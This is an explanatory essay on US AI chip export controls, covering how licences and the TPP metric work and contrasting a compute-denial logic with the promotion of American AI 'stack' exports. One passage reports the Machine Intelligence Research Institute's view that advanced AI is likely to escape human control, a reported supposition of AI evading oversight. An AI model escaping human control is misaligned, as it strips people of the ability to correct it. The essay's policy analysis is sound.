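# Denying Compute or Exporting the Technology Stack: The Two Logics of US AI Chip Export Controls

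## How chip export controls work and what they can aim at

US export controls on AI chips are rules about who outside the United States may buy, receive or use the processors that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls began in October 2022, mainly to keep such chips from China, and BIS has widened them several times since. They have also acquired a second aim, to get American chips, and the cloud services and models that run on them, into as many friendly countries as possible.

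On Monday 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted on both aims at once. It announced a rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that tightens the controls, chiefly against Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries. It also named 33 groups of companies that will sell American AI abroad with government help, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. In its statement on the rule, BIS (2026) committed the country to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" and, in the same sentence, to keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security. (American officials now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in such documents where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI", under an executive order on the subject. The change is one of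 wording.)

Either aim makes sense alone, but the two can conflict because they concern the same chips and often the same countries. A shipment to a data centre in Malaysia is both a sale for American industry and a possible route to China. Can one policy serve both aims, and if not, which should give way?

### Why the controls fall on chips

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, engineers run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights over and over. Almost all of that work is multiplying tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first designed for games and 3D graphics, are far better at this than ordinary processors because they do many such multiplications at the same time (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A finished model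 needs the same kind of chip every time somebody uses it.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts often use as a unit of measure, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), the Diffusion Rule (a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, since removed) would have begun to control a model's weights at that size. Ten thousand H100s would need about four months, and in practice a good deal longer, because no real training run keeps its chips at their peak.

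AI's demand for computing is growing faster than chips are improving, so better chips alone do not reduce the number needed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, which is growth of about 1.6 times a year. They estimate that AI's demand for computing doubles every six to ten months, or grows 2.3 to 4 times a year. Developers make up the difference mostly with more chips and longer runs.

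Few companies can supply those chips. Nvidia leads the market by a wide margin, and AMD is its main rival in GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, but not enough to shift the market much. Nvidia and AMD design their chips and outsource the manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three firms make nearly all of it.

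This concentration makes chip controls practicable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for governing AI through computing power: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can cut a buyer off from the supply of chips, and computing power can be measured in operations. These reasons apply less well to data and algorithms, which people can copy and send anywhere.

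### The licence, step by step

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out the parts of the Act that the bureau relies on. They allow it to regulate exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country; to keep lists of foreign persons and uses that it judges a threat; and to change its rules without first asking for comment, as it did in November 2026. Commerce investigates violations, which GAO, Congress's audit office, describes as the department's exclusive responsibility, and the Justice Department prosecutes the criminal cases.

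A company that wants to sell a rack of H100 servers to a foreign buyer first checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on a score for its computing power, which is calculated in the next part of this section.

Whether a chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can belong to more than one. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts their number at more than 20. Group D:1 contains countries that concern BIS for general national security reasons, and D:4 contains those that concern it over missile technology.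 Exporting a 3A090 chip to a country in any of these three groups requires a licence. The November rule extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (the movement of legally exported chips to a barred buyer or country). A sale to a German company in Germany needs no such licence.

A buyer's nationality can matter more than its location. Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has applied to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is treated as Chinese. Some exporters doubted whether this still held after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) recounts that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that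 it did. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all American goods. In September 2025 it extended its lists to cover affiliates of the organisations on them, but it suspended the extension within weeks, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

If the company needs a licence, it applies, and officials review the application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can show why the sale should be an exception. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. How close a licence requirement comes to a ban therefore depends almost entirely on the review policy. In its October 2023 rule, BIS set a presumption of denial for the arms-embargoed countries and a presumption of approval for most of the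 other countries on the list.

BIS can change its review policy without changing the control list. In January 2026, it kept some chips on the list but published new terms in the Federal Register for reviewing their export to China. One term caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Another requires the recipient to screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network.

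Exporters do not always need an individual licence. BIS writes licence exceptions for particular kinds of sale, and it can approve a company in advance as a validated end user. That company may then receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment.

### Measuring a chip

The score that decides most cases is total processing performance, or TPP. The legal definition, which *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) quotes from the 3A090 entry, is

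TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. "MacTOPS" means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step in multiplying tables of numbers, and the 2 is there because it counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually publish a speed that already counts both, so the sum is simpler in practice: published speed in trillions, times bit length.

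*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) takes the H100's speed from Nvidia's specification, which lists 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. The TPP is then 989 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes a shortcut that works only when at least half the numbers in the table are zero. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut, so using the higher figure would wrongly double the TPP.

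Multiplying by bit length keeps TPP steady across number formats, because doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long gives the same result. The main threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. BIS also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. The November rule applies to those that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

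TPP does not measure how much memory a chip has (80 gigabytes on the H100), how fast that memory delivers data (3,350 gigabytes a second) or how fast the chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips (900 gigabytes a second). All three affect how well thousands of chips work together, and chip designers have taken advantage of their omission.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, and they can be shipped from there to Shenzhen without entering the United States. US export law ordinarily covers American-origin goods and foreign goods in which controlled American parts make up more than a small share of the value (a quarter, for most destinations). A chip made in Taiwan could fall outside both categories.

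The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by applying US export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is itself the product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip is covered because chip designers rely on American design software and every leading factory uses some American tools. The rule therefore binds TSMC as well as Nvidia, so a Chinese company cannot simply design its own AI chip and have TSMC manufacture it.

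BIS has several versions of this rule. The one for advanced computing took its present form in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS removed most of that document in November 2026 but kept this version, including its worldwide reach, as Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

Chip manufacturers may not know who is behind an order, so BIS shifts the burden of proof. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre AI chips under 3A090 unless they can overcome that presumption in one of a few approved ways. The number of ways available depends on who designed the chip and where the designer's parent company is based, and the November rule removed some of them.

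### The rules of 2022 to 2024

Before October 2022, the United States mostly restricted particular Chinese buyers, such as companies on the Entity List, and military users. A civilian firm could still buy the best chips and pass them on. The October 2022 rule covered the whole country. It restricted chips that had both a computing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, slightly exceeded the first threshold and exactly met the second. The rule also restricted the equipment Chinese factories could use to make their own advanced chips.

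Nvidia responded with the A800 and then the H800, versions for China that had the same computing power but were legal because the connection between chips was slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed condition, so a high TPP alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, because a designer could otherwise have split one powerful processor into several small ones that each fell below the threshold. Because Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries abroad, BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries and introduced the headquarters test.

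Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is about 2,370, roughly 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory delivers data faster. That makes it well suited to running trained models, where memory speed is often the bottleneck.

In December 2024 BIS targeted what China needed to make its own AI chips. It added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment to the control list. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to such equipment, so that foreign toolmakers could no longer supply China with tools that American companies were barred from selling it. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

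All three rules controlled the movement of goods. A Chinese company that rented time on H100s in a foreign data centre received no goods. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler told Congress this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The November 2026 rule targets this practice, known as remote access.

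### Two logics

BIS can use these controls for quite different purposes. It can set a threshold low or high, move a country between groups, or replace a presumption of denial with one of approval. The right choice depends on what one thinks AI is.

On one view, AI resembles a weapon, or the material for one, and the right policy is nonproliferation, which means stopping or slowing the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups. The model is nuclear policy, in which governments guard enriched uranium and plutonium because they cannot keep the physics secret. Ansari quotes a description of the 2022 and 2023 controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. BIS reasons similarly in its November rule, warning that a rival could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

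On the other view, AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing. Such a technology has uses across most of the economy and improves as they multiply, because each new use brings its makers money and experience. A government that holds this view worries less about who has AI than about whose AI they use. President Trump's executive order on AI exports sets the goal of having American AI technologies and standards "adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. The under secretary for international trade goes further in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), treating sales to allies as necessary for keeping the American lead in AI.

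The first view leads to a policy of compute denial, which means keeping a rival from obtaining or using advanced AI chips so that it cannot build or run frontier AI at scale. The second leads to stack export, which means promoting foreign sales of American AI as a package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications.

| | Compute denial | Stack export |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A weapon, or the material for one | A platform on which other countries build |
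| Who should have it | The United States and trusted allies; others under conditions; rivals not at scale | Any partner willing to buy American |
| What counts as success | A wide and lasting gap in computing power between the United States and its rivals | American chips, models and standards in use across most of the world |
| What counts as failure | A rival trains or runs frontier AI on American chips | Partners build on Chinese chips and models |

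Few people in the debate hold either view without exceptions. Hardly anyone who favours denial wants to stop sales to Britain or Japan, and most supporters of stack export would keep the best chips from the Chinese military. Supporters of both policies also assume that the American lead in chips gives Washington power over what other countries do. Denying chips uses that power now, at the risk that the refused customers will find or build another supplier, while selling them tries to preserve it, at the risk that buyers will use the chips against the United States.

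*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records an early complaint that the United States had imposed the controls too soon and would have done better to keep China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before the controls began in October 2022, so waiting would have gained little. Much of this disagreement is factual and concerns how fast a rival can replace American chips and whether it would have tried as hard without the controls.

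## The case for denying compute to rivals

In September 2022, a few weeks before the first controls on AI chips, President Biden's national security adviser abandoned an old rule of thumb. American export policy had followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the times no longer allowed this. For the most basic technologies, among which he counted advanced processors and memory, the aim was now "as large of a lead as possible". (In 2026 The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) still described the "Sullivan doctrine" as staying several generations ahead, which is a good deal milder than what he said.)

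Under a sliding scale, each new American chip allows an older one to be sold to rivals. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, the older chips stay restricted too. A fixed threshold, such as the 4,800 TPP in entry 3A090, then widens the lead without further rule changes, provided officials refuse licences above it, because the best chip China can buy stays the same while the best American chip improves.

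Sullivan cited Russia as evidence. The United States and its allies had cut off much of Russia's supply of technology earlier that year, and he said Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could both prevent harm and serve as a "new strategic asset" that hurts an adversary and over time weakens its forces.

He was speaking of chips in general, and AI was one item on his list of computing technologies. Applied to AI, the argument for compute denial goes like this:

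1. Frontier AI will give whoever has it large military, cyber and weapons-related power.
2. Building frontier AI, and running it at scale, takes a very large amount of computing power.
3. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects that officials can count and that only a few firms can make.
4. So a coalition of the countries where those firms operate can keep a rival short of computing power, and in that way hold a lead in AI.

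The case also involves a value judgement that an American lead in AI is better than parity or a Chinese lead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this judgement openly. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that China's government has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the United States in AI.

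### What frontier AI could do for a rival

The preamble to the Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains the US government's view of the danger by citing the intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment. The assessment warned that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist in abuses such as mass surveillance. BIS wrote, for example, that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice to people who lack the training to make such weapons.

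Chip denial addresses some of these dangers better than others. A terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen needs access to only one capable model, and a large state already has the chemists and biologists it would need. Against China, the case therefore rests mostly on military, cyber and economic power, where the amount of AI a country can run matters.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, goes furthest in describing that power. AI might give a state weapons that let it subdue others without touching their nuclear deterrent, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Or it might undo the deterrent itself by locating a country's nuclear-armed submarines, which protect it because nobody can find them all.

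These are all forecasts, and BIS hedged its own findings with "potential" and "may". Amodei's argument rests on a weaker assumption, that China's AI systems are only as good as those of the US. He argues that China could probably still direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and that it has a large industrial base to build on. He therefore thinks parity in AI could be enough to put China well ahead in everything else.

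### Why computing power decides who has it

The second premise rests on scaling laws, the pattern in which a model's performance improves in a fairly regular way as developers train it with more computing power and more data to match. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase in training cost adds 20 percentage points: a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

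Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its score on standard tests, and say that scaling laws have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. This is strong evidence that computing power matters, but weaker evidence about how much a rival with half the chips would lose, because data and methods improved over the same years.

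In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2. Another jump of that size, which he thought possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people needs. Few organisations could afford that, and it would be very hard to hide. Belfield acknowledges assuming that the trend continues. He says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws began to fail or if algorithms improved enough to do without the chips.

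In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $6 million for the model R1 was built on. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. To some people, it seemed that good models were now cheap enough to make chip controls pointless.

Amodei wrote his essay to answer this. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, and he guesses that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's model came close to American ones that were seven to ten months older, so its much lower cost was roughly in line with the trend. A method that halves the cost of a given model also lets developers train a better one for the old price. Better models are worth so much that developers do this and increase their total spending too. American and Chinese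 developers both adopt the new methods, so the side with more chips keeps its advantage.

He added that DeepSeek was not short of chips. Reports put its stock at 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He wanted to prevent China from getting millions of chips.

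The reasoning is sound about relative strength but weaker if what matters is a fixed level of ability. Suppose a model of a certain quality can find the flaws in a power grid's software. Falling costs will bring that model within reach of a country with few chips, however far ahead the leader is by then.

### Running the models

Countries also need chips to run AI systems after training them. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. Each copy needs chips, so a country with the same model but a tenth of the chips could run only 1,000. The same limit applies to copies that write software or look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

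Denying chips to a rival state can still limit it after a model has leaked, because a state that steals the weights needs chips to use them widely. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that American companies cannot realistically secure their model weights against the most capable states. Trying would take years and drive out Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. A state that downloads an open-weight model also needs chips to use it widely, so one can support chip denial without wanting to ban open-weight models. Amodei denied in July 2026 that Anthropic had lobbied for such a ban, according to Chen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*.

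Running models has also become part of training them. Developers now teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which they run the model many times on a problem and strengthen whatever led to the right answers. A chip like the H20, which has fast memory, is therefore more useful to a developer than its low TPP suggests. American companies could still sell the H20 to China when Amodei wrote his essay, and he thought the government should ban those sales.

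### Why chips are the thing to control

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are very hard to make, and more computing power makes a more capable model just as more fissile material makes a bigger explosion.

Belfield thinks AI chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of nuclear exporters, oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments can run the whole scheme.

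Chips also go out of date. A country can store uranium for decades, but a developer relying on stockpiled chips falls behind within a few years, so cutting off its supply does damage fairly soon. Chips can also have built-in safeguards, which is why *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls AI chips far more manageable than uranium. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two possible safeguards. A chip could measure how long signals take to reach it from several known points, work out roughly which country it is in, and shut down if it is not allowed there. Or it could stop working unless its supplier regularly renewed a cryptographic permit. They present these features as a supplement to export controls, and expect them to reduce smuggling but not end it.

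Amodei does not think the controls have to stop all smuggling. He argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips may be hard to move in secret.

### One chip for the hospital and the army

One objection is that export controls cannot separate military from civilian uses of AI. The same chips train weapons-targeting systems, medical software and chatbots, so controls meant to limit a rival's military also restrict civilian uses such as medicine.

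Supporters of denial agree that nobody can separate civilian from military uses, but conclude that governments therefore have to control the computing power behind both. An official in Washington can approve a sale to a Chinese hospital group, but has little means of finding out how the chips are being used a year later. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, argues that in China there is "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so that civilian breakthroughs flow directly to the security services. Belfield argues that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then a thief may already have it. A limit on computing power can apply before training.

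The reply rebuts the idea that a promise of civilian use is enough, but it does not show that the wider control's benefits outweigh its harms, which grow the more civilian and military uses are mixed. Amodei says in a footnote that his goal is to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life, which he thinks everyone should have. But a ban on the chips takes away some of those benefits along with some of the military ones. The White House tried to soften this effect in the Diffusion Rule. Its fact sheet said the rule would keep countries of concern from training advanced AI on American chips while still permitting uses "from telecommunications to banking". Enforcing that distinction again requires checking what a chip is for, though only to separate training a frontier model from everything else.

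### Whom to refuse

Supporters of denial favour different policies. The narrowest is to refuse chips to military users: the armed forces, weapons laboratories and the firms that supply them. This was roughly American policy before October 2022. It costs American companies little and does not restrict civilian buyers. But it works only if the government can identify military users, which supporters of wider controls think is impossible in China.

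A broader policy denies advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Sullivan calls this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few critical technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. He opposes full decoupling and says that trade in farm products and household goods has benefited American families. The policy restricts few goods. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the best AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But it shuts out every company and university in China.

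The broadest policy limits chip sales to nearly every country. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rules from October 2022 to December 2024 restricted sales to specific destinations and end users, whereas the Diffusion Rule applied worldwide. It exempted 18 close allies and put a country cap on most others. The reasoning is that Chinese buyers can get around a ban on China by buying in countries with weaker controls, and that a third country with enough chips could build frontier AI of its own.

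Belfield proposes a different worldwide scheme, a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would build on the controls imposed since October 2022, which he regards as the start of a nonproliferation regime. The nuclear treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries with an approved system for regulating frontier AI. Countries could qualify later, so even China would have a path to buying the chips, which the present controls do not offer. Belfield admits that countries left outside would have a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. They could also complain, as they do about the nuclear treaty, that the agreement divides the world into those allowed a dangerous capability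 and those not.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, often cited for the comparison with uranium, does not fit neatly into any of these policies. It proposes tracking high-end chips everywhere and gives priority to denying them to "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. It relies mainly on deterrence to hold China back. Hendrycks and his co-authors do want inspectors to catch chips being smuggled from Singapore to China, but they also suggest that Washington encourage China to guard its own chips, much as it helped Russia secure loose uranium after the Soviet collapse. The paper supports the second and third premises, but gives much less support to the idea of holding a lasting lead over China.

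### Prevention, delay and the critical period

The strength of the case also depends on what denial is supposed to achieve. If the aim is prevention, a single failure can defeat it. That standard is sensible when the target is a terrorist group, but very hard to meet against a country with China's resources. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a different kind of prevention. Their institute believes that advanced AI is likely to escape human control, and a lead for one country would not reduce that danger, which concerns them most. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they therefore propose using chip controls to enforce an international halt to frontier AI, in the United States as well as in China.

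Delay is easier to achieve. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, and both sides share the gains, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can train the leader's present model about 20 months later. The value of that delay depends on what the leader does with the time, and the leader has to secure it again with each generation of models. Sullivan seems content with that. He wrote in 2026 that the contest with China "has no end date" and that the work would take decades. On that timescale, though, the growth of a Chinese chip industry is a serious drawback, because the United States will still be competing when that industry matures.

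Amodei's argument covers a much shorter period. In January 2025 he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips to make. Unless China could get those chips too, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Since AI can help to build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that even a tenfold speedup from automated research would fit a decade of progress into a year. Someone who believes this can accept that China will have good chips of its own by the mid-2030s, because they expect the outcome to be settled by then. But if the decisive period is longer than expected, or has no clear end, the policy becomes the same as Sullivan's, with the same drawbacks.

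Some people accept these premises but think that trying to win a race is dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a rival to sabotage any project that seems about to give one state control over the rest. Barnett and Scher think a US national project to dominate AI would carry a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI.

Amodei has become more insistent since his 2025 essay. At Davos in January 2026, he compared American sales of advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. In a policy piece the same year, Anthropic described two futures for 2028, one with democracies well ahead and one with China close to the frontier, and said that looser restrictions on computing power could lead to the second. In September, he called for stricter controls on both chips and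 chipmaking equipment, and China's foreign ministry responded by calling for cooperation instead of confrontation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed his position to business motives. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in the outcome, but that does not settle whether his premises are true. In another 2026 essay, Amodei listed the controls among measures that "preserve optionality" but wrote that these were "not enough".

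### What has to be true

As a policy towards China, compute denial depends on several factual claims:

- More computing power has to keep producing abilities that matter in war and espionage. If useful ability levels off, or cheap models prove good enough, a lead in chips loses most of its value.
- Smuggled and rented chips have to remain a small part of what China would otherwise buy. Amodei can tolerate tens of thousands of smuggled chips, but not millions.
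- China must be unable to make enough good chips of its own during the period that counts. Belfield wrote in 2024 that this was "years if not decades away".
- The controls must not have brought that day forward by more than they have held China back. Sullivan, too, replies that China's drive for its own chips came first, but that does not show that Chinese companies would have bought Huawei's chips as readily with Nvidia's on sale.
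- Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have to keep taking part. Belfield thinks they do so out of shared concern about China and loyalty to the alliance, and Sullivan complains that the Trump administration has undermined allied alignment.
- The United States has to turn its lead in computing into something useful. Sullivan warns that inventing a technology first is not enough if others put it to work faster, and he wants the world's digital economy to run on American chip designs, cloud services and standards.

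## The case for exporting the American technology stack

Sullivan wants the world's digital economy to run on American technology, but he also wants strict controls. Others make the spread of American technology the main goal and think strict controls hinder it. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, measured success by market share. In his view, the United States will have won if most of the world runs on American chips and models in a few years, and lost if it runs on Huawei's. He was reasoning from Silicon Valley, where the company with the most developers on its platform often beats a company with a somewhat better product.

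Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, made much the same argument to investors in May 2025. He said China already had AI and the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American platforms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that promoting "full-stack American solutions" (everything from chips to finished applications) strengthens national security and deepens ties with allies, according to the South China Morning Post.

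In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House made it official policy to supply the whole American AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, on the grounds that countries that could not buy American would turn to its rivals. The plan told the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on what MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes as "secure, full-stack AI export packages". But it also called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, and pressing allies not to take over the sales that American firms lose through controls.

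### How sales are meant to build a lead

The argument starts with the claim that foreign sales help fund research. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells ten thousand or ten million of them, so extra sales help pay for the next design. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $130.5 billion and spent $12.9 billion, about 10% of its revenue, on research and development. At that ratio, losing $10 billion in foreign sales would cut its research and development spending by about $1 billion.

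The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* cites figures for the whole semiconductor industry to show what is at stake. American companies hold 50.4 percent of the world market, but American buyers account for only 19.2 percent of demand, so the American industry would be far smaller without its foreign customers.

Those figures cover all semiconductors, though. American cloud companies are the biggest buyers of AI chips, so Nvidia depends less on foreign customers than a maker of phone or car chips does. A refused licence also doesn't always mean lost revenue. When buyers want more of the best chips than TSMC can make, as they have most of the time since 2023, Nvidia can sell the same chip to somebody else. The argument about research funding is strongest when supply is plentiful or the chip has no other market.

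The second link is software. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers use its graphics chips for work other than graphics. It comes with libraries of ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying tables of numbers or passing results between chips. Students who learn to program GPUs usually learn on CUDA, and researchers tend to publish code for Nvidia's chips first. New companies then hire those students and use that code. Each user makes the chips a little more useful to the next one, which economists call a network effect.

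Customers then find it expensive to leave. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing, and a rival's chips would do the same work for $80 million. If rewriting its software and retraining its staff costs $50 million, switching pays for itself in two and a half years, and the company may well do it. If switching costs $150 million, it takes seven and a half years to pay off, longer than the chips are likely to stay competitive, so the company keeps its current supplier. The rival therefore needs a much better or much cheaper chip to win the customer.

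*America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an article in the Washington Examiner, argues that a country which builds its hospitals, power grids or financial system on American AI also adopts American standards for privacy, security and accountability. It describes this choice as "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure is in place.

Experience with telecoms equipment supports a weaker version of that claim. Huawei sold network gear cheaply around the world, including to small American carriers, before Washington decided it was a security risk. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse American carriers for removing Huawei's and ZTE's equipment, and in December 2024 it had to add about $3 billion. Reversing the choice was possible, but it cost nearly $5 billion for a small part of one country's network, and many poorer countries could not afford to do the same.

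Finally, if Nvidia wins an order that would otherwise have gone to Huawei, Huawei loses revenue, production experience and customers who would have helped fix its software. Chipmakers improve by making chips, because engineers use each production run to find the defects in the last one, and software improves as users report what fails. But the lost order hurts Huawei only if it had chips to sell. If it cannot meet demand at home, it loses little by missing an order abroad.

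### Where the lock-in is weak

The largest customers are the least tied to Nvidia. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Most AI programmers now work in frameworks such as PyTorch, which handle much of the CUDA code for them, and AI coding tools make the rest easier to rewrite. Lock-in is stronger for a hospital system or a bank that has spent years building its own software on one supplier's products and has few engineers available to rewrite it.

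Customers can switch models more easily than chips. A developer who uses a model over a network can often replace it by changing a few lines of code. Chinese open-weight models also run well on American chips, so selling a country the hardware does not ensure that it will use American models. This is one reason to sell the whole stack as a package, bundling easily replaced layers such as models with harder-to-replace layers such as chips.

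Lock-in also depends on the customer trusting its supplier. In the example above, the company compared bills of $100 million and $80 million. If it fears that Washington might cut off its chips, it also has to consider the risk of having none, and even an inferior alternative becomes worth buying. Export controls, or even the threat of them, can therefore weaken the dependence that exports create.

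### What the history of technology adds

The best scholarly support for this side comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that when an industrial revolution changed which country had the strongest economy, the new leader was the one that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, a process that took decades. He thinks a common explanation, that the winner dominated the newest, fastest-growing industries and collected the profits while it was ahead, gives too much weight to being first.

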